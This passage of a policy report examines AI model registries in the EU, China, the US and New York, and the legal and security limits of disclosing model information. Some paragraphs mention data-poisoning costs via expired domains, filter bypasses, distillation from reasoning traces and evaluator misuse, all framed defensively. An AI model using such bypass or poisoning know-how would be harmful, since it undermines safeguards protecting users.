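- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if someone has shown that the model makes harm in such a field easier.

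The second and third conditions cover some models that don't meet the first. For example, training a model with 150 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the compute threshold. The fourth condition matters more for efficient models. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need an entry only if someone had demonstrated that it had a dangerous ability, and the proposal doesn't require anyone to test for one.

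McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before giving the public access to it. They considered requiring registration earlier, as with new drugs in the United States, which companies must register before clinical trials. They decided against it because early entries would be less reliable and would cover many models that are never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its weights leak. Their rule would also not cover models that developers use only internally.

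The table gives the information they would require and their reasons for it.

| Field | What the developer enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, model and version names, release date, status, emergency contacts | Shows who is responsible and whom to call |
| Openness | Licence; whether users get the weights, data or code | Nobody can withdraw an open model, so it may need different rules |
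| Size | Total and active parameters, to within 10% | Rough guide to ability |
| Compute | Total for all training, to within 10% | Rough guide to ability |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; types, chosen from a list | Another guide to ability |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, unusual features | Makes size and compute comparable between models |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; any cloud provider | Indicates ability without revealing where the chips are |
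| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Thieves could misuse the model; helps governments set standards |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the developer's own tests, including attacks | Shows how the developer judges safety, while standard tests are still poor |
| Functions | What the model does, in a few plain sentences; other uses found | Lets lawmakers write rules for the risky uses |
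| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release, and what triggers a response | Real use brings out behaviour that tests miss |

The 10% tolerance for compute is much stricter than the EU's 30%. It is probably too strict, because the two standard ways of estimating compute differ by more than 10% on average. The required fields also leave out how many people use the model and whether the developer distilled it from a larger one. McKernon and colleagues chose not to ask where the training data came from, because they expected developers to resist.

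Developers already record much of this information for the EU's Model Documentation Form, but they only hand over the form if the AI Office asks for it. With a registry, officials would have the information when a model came out.

Only approved officials could read the full entries, but anyone could check whether a model was registered. The main penalty relies on this public check, because a company that used an unregistered model would break the law, much as an employer does by hiring someone without permission to work. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, and a foreign developer could not sell to them without it. McKernon and colleagues also propose fining developers that break the rules, generally by a percentage of turnover.

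Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. A new version in a registered family would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just add the version's name. A developer could exploit this rule by releasing four versions, each with 19% more compute than the last, which would double the compute without a full entry. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each version with the last full entry. The rule would also miss changes in behaviour that take little compute, such as the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable.

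Hadfield adds that a registry could work as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the regulator could suspend the registration of similar models. Customers' software might check a model's registration each time it sent a request, so a suspension could take effect very quickly. But every product built on the model would stop working, so a regulator would probably hesitate to suspend a popular model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open model for its own use should have to check its registration.

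### China's filings

China has the most extensive registry system. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares it with Britain's. The Chinese rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every AI service open to the public, even foreign ones.

The company files proof of its identity, names a responsible employee and describes the algorithm's data sources and design. It also assesses the algorithm's security using an official template that differs by type of algorithm, such as recommendation algorithms or generative AI. The company's product description includes the number of monthly active users, which is not on McKernon and colleagues' list.

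A company with a large generative model must also submit its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials then test the model and consult the company, often in several rounds. As the keyword list shows, the system is also used to control what people can read, so a government that copied these requirements would need to leave some out.

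According to Pi and colleagues, a company can't legally launch a service until it has a registration number, and some app stores ask for the number before they list an app. McKernon and colleagues describe a looser rule, under which companies report basic data within ten days of publication. The accounts may differ partly because the original rules for algorithms differ from the later practice for large models. Companies must report changes within ten working days.

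By November 2025, the registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and about 87% of the entries were for generative AI. Subsidies may explain some of the growth, since Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. The public sees only a few facts about each entry, such as the company, the product and its purpose, in separate Word files that cannot all be searched at once.

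Even these brief entries show who is active in the market. DeepSeek's first registration appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. A foreign official could have noticed the company on the list, but the public fields would not have shown how capable its models were. Chinese officials receive much more information, though Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check it and doubt that officials can verify all of it.

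### Notification and the high-risk database in the EU

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute condition for the systemic-risk class, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before training ends, earlier than it would under McKernon and colleagues' registry. But the notification contains much less than that registry would. The developer must show that the model meets the condition, mainly by giving the compute total and the method behind it. It may also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Test results and security measures come later, in the Model Report.

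The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet. Without it, a company that wants to know whether a model it builds on is classed as systemic-risk must ask the developer or rely on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's.

Unlike registries of models, the EU's database of high-risk systems covers products by their use, such as tools for education, law enforcement or migration. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the duties for most of these systems to December 2027. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for systems in high-risk areas if their developers consider them exempt, but lawmakers kept the requirement.

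The form for the EU database of high-risk AI systems has no field for the general-purpose model a product is built on. If the AI Office found a fault in a model, it could not use the database to find the hiring tools or exam-marking systems that depend on it unless such a field were added.

### The American rule and New York's law

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this. Developers would have reported every quarter on their training runs and their plans for the next six months. That would have given the government more warning than any of the other schemes, although McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports were too frequent.

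The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. In February 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States still had no registration regime specifically for AI.

New York has since adopted a filing requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. The amendment defines "large frontier developers" by revenue instead of compute, which narrows the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

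From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's name and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%, and often will not have any. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

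None of the listed items describes a model, so the law creates a register of companies. The office will publish the names of developers that have filed, but a customer could not use that list to check a particular model. The office may be able to add questions about models, because the statement must by law contain "all the information required by the office".

A company that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Other penalties may apply, but the daily fine alone would not deter a company with something to hide. New York may learn more about models from a separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

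### What government registers reveal and omit

Canada and the UK publish registers of the AI systems their public bodies use. These registers list uses of AI rather than models, but researchers can read every entry, so they are the best evidence on how registers work in practice.

Canada released its register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The register shows that 86% of the systems are for the government's own employees, and that Microsoft supplied 46 of them, far more than most other vendors. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Many emphasise efficiency without mentioning errors, and few explain how staff learn to use the system.

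One entry covers Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any system in the register, but the entry contains almost no information about how officers respond to a flag.

Other systems may be missing altogether. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications. The government may have left it out or entered it under another name, and a reader can't tell which.

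The UK's register had about 80 records by 2025. Central government bodies must contribute, but nobody outside them checks the entries and there is no penalty for leaving a system out. Pi and colleagues followed the entry for a police tool that predicts the risk of domestic abuse. Published in 2022, it lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before the police start using the tool. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the entry didn't show that the police had put the project on hold.

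Several of these problems would also affect a registry of models. Entries go out of date when organisations decide for themselves which changes to report, so a model registry needs deadlines and penalties. China has both, though Pi and colleagues did not measure whether its entries are more accurate. Names would cause even more trouble than they did with Chinook, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. Each version would need its own identifier, preferably with a code calculated from the weights. Developers would also be tempted to describe their models as vaguely as government departments describe their tools, so regulators should ask for error rates and test settings on the form where they can.

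The Canadian criticism about training and human judgement applies less to registers of models. A developer can't know how a border officer will respond to a flag, so that information belongs in a register of uses. The two kinds of register would be more useful if both used the same identifier for a model, because a regulator that discovered a fault in a model could then find the public bodies that relied on it. Pi and colleagues similarly suggest linking registers to incident reports.

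### Arguments for and against

The main argument for a registry is that regulators could learn of a model before its release, in time to compare the developer's entry with earlier ones and decide what to test. They would also see what all the leading developers were doing, while each developer can only guess at its rivals' work.

A registry would also give the regulator a named person to question and signed claims to check. The regulator could then penalise a false claim without having to prove that the model had harmed anyone. This would matter most where regulators lack the EU's power to demand information. EU regulators already have that power, so a registry would mostly save them time.

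Most of the fields cover facts that a well-run company already has, though critics worry about the burden on developers. A small company that fine-tunes a specialised biology model may find the form harder to complete, and it would come under the fourth condition if the total compute passed 10^23 FLOP. Duplication could become a bigger nuisance, because a developer might have to file in several countries that define compute differently. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations.

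The worry that a registry could lead to licensing is more serious. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to sell a model, whereas under a registry it only has to provide information. McKernon and colleagues say their proposal is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licences, mandatory off-switches and pauses in development among the measures a registry would make possible. Once customers may use only registered models and officials can suspend a registration, the registry already works much like a licensing system.

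China's system shows how registration can turn into approval. It began with recommendation algorithms and now includes official tests of large models. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft standard under which a model would have to answer a set percentage of official questions "correctly". Lawmakers elsewhere could limit this shift by requiring officials to accept any complete entry and by requiring a separate law for any new condition. Some will welcome the shift, since regulators may one day have good reasons to keep a model off the market.

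The risk of theft is the hardest objection to answer. A full registry would put descriptions of every leading developer's designs, test results and security measures in one place, and McKernon and colleagues point out that hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. Their proposal omits data centre locations for security but includes successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which a thief could use straight away. The registry could hold identifiers, contacts, compute figures and a list of tests, while developers keep the detailed results until an official needs them.

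## Legal limits and security risks of disclosure

The legal limits and security risks of disclosure depend on who receives the information. For example, a developer may be entitled to keep something from the public but still have to show it to a regulator.

Publication is the hardest form of disclosure to justify. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken steps to protect, so publication permanently destroys the secrecy it depends on. It also makes the information available to rivals and thieves. A regulator can receive much more because it has a legal duty to keep secrets, but members of the public may be able to request its files and hackers may break into them. Outside experts often understand models better than a regulator's staff, but they may also work for the developer's competitors, and a small testing firm is unlikely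 to be as secure as a government.

### EU confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

A developer can't use Article 78 to refuse a request, because the article governs how officials handle secrets after they receive them. Article 53 applies the same confidentiality rules to trade secrets in the technical documentation, which would make little sense if developers could leave those secrets out.

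The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 adds rules for the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess their information security, and the experts must declare their interests and commit to confidentiality. A developer that doubts an expert's independence can submit its reasons, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert isn't independent. That standard is hard for a developer to meet because it can't see the expert's contracts.

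The regulation has no rule about where experts work next. Someone who has studied one developer's safety filters could join a rival a month later, still bound to secrecy but remembering what they learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies' models may unintentionally pass on know-how.

Secrets can also leak through a developer's right to see the evidence against it. Suppose a start-up that builds on a developer's model complains to the Commission and encloses its product designs. Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the developer can get every document mentioned in them, with the start-up's secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not tell the developer what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor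 within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission.

Companies have an incentive to call everything a secret, so the Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it. The company then has a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing, which leaves little time to get a court order blocking it. These procedures cover information obtained for proceedings that could lead to a fine. In evaluations before that stage, developers are protected only by the general duty of confidentiality in Article 78.

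EU disclosure rules must be proportionate. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, but lawmakers can limit both for a legitimate aim if they go no further than necessary. Confidential disclosure to the AI Office passes this test fairly easily. A duty to publish a complete data mixture would need a much stronger justification, which helps explain why the public summary uses such broad bands.

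### Trade secrets as property

American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property for public use without compensation. In the leading case, Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto objected to the disclosure of safety data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides.

The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law allowed disclosure, and Monsanto still submitted data so that it could sell pesticides. It therefore had no reasonable expectation that this later data would stay secret, and no claim over its disclosure. Even where there was a taking, the company's remedy was money, not an order to stop the disclosure.

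Oregon relied on similar reasoning to defend a law that makes drug companies report the reasons for large price increases. The state may publish a reported trade secret if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be a taking. The court weighed the economic harm, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. An AI developer might have a stronger argument about expectations, because drug companies have long expected heavy regulation.

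xAI made a takings claim against AB 2013, California's training-data law, in December 2025. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that data sets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too general. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company did not allege that its own data sets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. It discussed the industry in general and admitted that many companies' data sets overlap.

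xAI's best argument may be about older models. AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, although the governor signed it only in September 2024, so Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that some developers had no warning. On the other hand, California had never promised them secrecy, as the federal government had promised Monsanto.

To survive a takings claim, a disclosure rule should apply to future products, state in advance what the government will publish, and exempt or pay for specific secrets the owner can identify.

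### Compelled speech

A company can also object to disclosing facts that aren't trade secrets, because the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
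- The most lenient test, from a 1985 case called Zauderer, also applies to commercial speech. It allows disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

Bernal applied the intermediate test to AB 2013 and, on 4 March 2026, refused to block the law while the case continued. In his order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models on the market. He said the idea that no consumer could use them "strains credulity". But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for example if evidence showed that high-level summaries were of little use.

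California will have more difficulty showing that the summaries inform anyone if they are vaguer, but requiring more detail will give developers stronger trade-secret claims.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law while the case proceeds, so the case would continue even if California won.

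The Ninth Circuit's earlier rulings, including X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), give some idea of which disclosures it will accept. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains the climate rulings of 9 November.

| Law and year of ruling | What companies must disclose | Ninth Circuit's view |
|---|---|---|
| California, social media content (2024) | How they define and handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Likely unconstitutional |
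| California, children's online safety (2024) | Risks of their services to children, and plans to reduce them | Likely unconstitutional |
| Oregon, drug prices (2025) | Costs, profits and reasons for price increases | Constitutional |
| California, emissions (2026) | Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Likely constitutional |
| California, emissions (2026) | Emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders | Likely unconstitutional |
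| California, climate risk (2026) | Their judgement of climate-related financial risks | Likely unconstitutional |

Companies generally have to disclose facts about their own products and operations, but not their opinions on contested harms. AB 2013 mostly requires such facts. California's SB 53 is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve predictions much like the climate ones. SB 53's requirement that developers publish their safety frameworks looks safer, since the X Corp. judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already have.

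xAI is also asking the Supreme Court to change the law. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company supports the drug industry's appeal in the Oregon case. It argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that a company which has said nothing isn't engaged in commercial speech at all. Otherwise, states could make Rolex explain its prices or Apple report on its suppliers' labour practices. The November climate rulings weaken the claim that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit, because the court refused to let California demand data about suppliers.

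On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to take the Oregon case. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, writes that the court eventually takes about 70% to 75% of the cases in which it makes this request. LawAI, the institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, warns that xAI's arguments would call many proposed AI transparency laws into question. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supports California, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can break large companies' control over what the public learns about AI.

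Reports to a regulator are easier to defend than public statements. In 2011, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a rule requiring investment managers to explain in confidence to the securities regulator why it should keep their holdings secret. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit suggested reserving strict scrutiny for reports that force companies to make political or ideological statements. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, objected that the court didn't need to settle the question and that its own children's safety ruling had applied strict scrutiny to reports to the state.

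To survive a free-speech challenge, a disclosure law should require facts about the company's own model and explain how those facts help the model's users. For instance, it could require developers to publish each dangerous-capability test, its settings and its score, but let them give their opinion of the overall risk confidentially to the regulator.

### Public-records requests

Information that a regulator receives in confidence may still become public if someone requests the regulator's files. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from others. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that the owner keeps private and the government has promised not to release. It may not cover the results of a government institute's own tests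 of a model, because nobody outside the government supplied them.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of risk from internal model use from California's public-records law. In the EU, the Commission can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Broad exemptions can defeat the purpose of a disclosure law. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. The industry put the total at over 10,500 by December 2023, and the state had not published any of the information. A workable law therefore needs to promise confidentiality only for specific types of information, make companies justify each claim, and fund enough staff to read the justifications.

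### Who could misuse the information

Competitors have the most to gain from learning a model's architecture and training methods. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, failed experiments took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2.1 million hours on an H100, or $6 million at $3 an hour. A rival who knew which experiments had failed could skip them. Attackers benefit too, since they can develop attacks on a similar open model and then try them on the original. Much of this information loses value as methods spread, so delaying publication by a year or two would remove most of the harm. A parameter count or compute total alone is of little use to anyone.

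Disclosing a data recipe, meaning the sources, proportions and filters a developer chose, also helps competitors. A list of crawled websites could help someone who wants to corrupt a model decide where to plant text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of a large public image collection by buying expired web domains for $60. A list published after training helps such an attacker only if the developer crawls the same sites again. A detailed description of a biology filter would show anyone who wants to build a biological weapon which documents to read.

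Descriptions of safeguards mainly help people who want to get around them. Security engineers usually aim for systems that stay secure even when attackers know the design, but AI filters don't yet meet that standard. It is fairly safe to publish how often a filter misses harmful requests overall, but not its exact thresholds or the prompts that get past it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a high-level description of a company's security architecture can create risks.

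Hazardous test results could help terrorists and criminals. A score on a virology test reveals little beyond which model performs best, but the transcript behind it may contain working instructions. Evaluators could also misuse their access. Charnock and colleagues give the extreme example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only version of the model to help with a cyberattack. In the United States, some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone produces it, so an evaluator might not be allowed to share a transcript containing it, even with the developer.

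### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Reasoning traces are unusually useful for copying a model because another model can learn from the steps as well as the answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The open model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's report on the accusation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026) notes that distillation is common. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. Reuters reported in November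 that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusations show why developers would want to hide raw reasoning from customers. OpenAI had already begun showing only summaries in 2024, partly for competitive reasons. But the Chinese companies allegedly used outputs that anyone could buy, not leaks from regulators or evaluators, so the accusations are a weak reason to withhold reasoning from a regulator. Regulators need it to judge how a model tends to behave. Still, 1,000 traces can be enough to copy a narrow skill, so an evaluator's collection would be worth stealing. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to read traces on the developer's servers.

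### When hackers break into the regulator

Regulators have lost companies' secrets to hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read earnings reports before publication. Traders who used the information made at least $4.1 million. In 2020, hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, then altered the text of some and leaked them. In January 2024, someone broke into a US government system that held security plans for chemical plants, although the agency in charge found no evidence that the intruder had taken any.

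Each additional copy increases the risk of a breach. Suppose a developer, a regulator and three expert firms hold the same file, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. A thief can also do harm with a forged version, as the vaccine case shows, so a regulator should be able to prove what the original contained.

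If a regulator inspects the most sensitive material at the developer's premises and keeps only its own notes and conclusions, it holds less information that could be leaked or stolen, but the developer then controls the evidence. A signed inventory and a hash of each file would at least let the regulator detect later changes.

### Safeguards and their costs

Other industries have long had to show secrets to outsiders, and Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods. In American patent cases, experts typically read the other side's source code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only short extracts. A similar room would suit filter designs and hazardous transcripts, but it would slow the work, and evaluators could not easily use their own software there.

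An evaluator who reads about a model in a secure room would also need separate evidence that the service offered to the public runs that model. Britain had a similar problem with the Chinese company Huawei, which from 2010 paid for a centre in England where staff with British security clearance examined the code of its telecoms equipment. In 2018, the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

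In a merger between competitors, a "clean team" of outsiders or isolated employees reads sensitive data and reports only its conclusions to the companies. The EU's rules on access to the file work similarly. Clean teams are expensive, and their members have to give up other work. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait one year after leaving government before joining a bank they supervised. A similar rule would help close the gap in the EU's regulation on experts, but AI evaluation is a small field and some of the best candidates would decline the role.

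Tiered filings give each audience a different version of the same information. Drug regulation has a useful precedent in the master file, which lets an ingredient supplier send its manufacturing secrets directly to the US Food and Drug Administration. The company that makes the finished drug can refer to the file without seeing it. An AI developer could file details of its base model in the same way, and companies that fine-tune the model could refer to them. Tiers might divide the information like this:

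| Information | Public | Regulator | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and methods | General design, range for size | Full description | What their test requires |
| Data recipe | Main sources, bands for amounts | Proportions, what filters removed and missed | Searches on the developer's servers |
| Safeguards | Types, overall miss rates | Thresholds, known ways around them | Access for testing |
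| Hazardous test results | Scores and settings | Transcripts, in a reading room | Transcripts in their own field |
| Reasoning traces | Short examples | Full traces, on the developer's servers | Full traces from their own tests |

Several versions take longer to prepare than one, and someone has to check that they agree.

Accounts that close automatically at the end of an evaluation limit the damage from a stolen password, particularly if each evaluator can open only the material they need. But an evaluator who discovers a mistake in the last week may not be able to repeat the test before losing access.

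An audit trail records who opened which file and what they did with it, which discourages leaks and helps investigators trace them. But it also shows the developer what the evaluators were looking for. As a compromise, the regulator or a third party that both sides trust could keep the trail sealed unless someone suspects a leak.

All these measures take up security and engineering staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single contact person at the developer and using common protocols so that the parties don't negotiate each evaluation from scratch. A large company can easily spare someone for the contact role, but doing so could be a serious burden for a start-up with 30 employees.

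### The developers' case for secrecy

xAI calls its training process its "secret sauce" and argues that disclosure would hand its advantage to rivals and weaken the incentive to invent better methods. This is a reasonable argument about detailed recipes. xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025, so it does go to some trouble to protect them. The lawsuit also suggests that secrets can leave with employees who change jobs, and they know far more than any disclosure form requires.

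The trade-secret claim is much weaker for general facts. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted AB 2013 summaries without going to court. xAI published its own limited summary the day after it sued, and said it revealed no trade secrets. These examples show that developers can publish something without losing their advantage, but the summaries were too general to prove that disclosure is harmless.

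Developers may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to competition or safety, such as avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI argues that a company may keep its internal analysis of its products' flaws private even if consumers want to know about it. If courts accepted that argument, a developer could refuse to publish evidence that its model was dangerous, even if the evidence contained no trade secrets and would not help attackers.

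Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards can probably manage the security risks. They add that companies often volunteer for outside evaluations, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. But companies have mostly volunteered to let outsiders query their models, which provides little evidence about the risks of showing outsiders a complete data recipe or the design of a filter. Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on such material from a leading developer.

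A regulator can handle this uncertainty by asking developers to explain, for each item they want to withhold, who would misuse it and how. A developer can easily do this for the threshold of a bioweapons filter but would struggle to do so for the total compute used to train a model.
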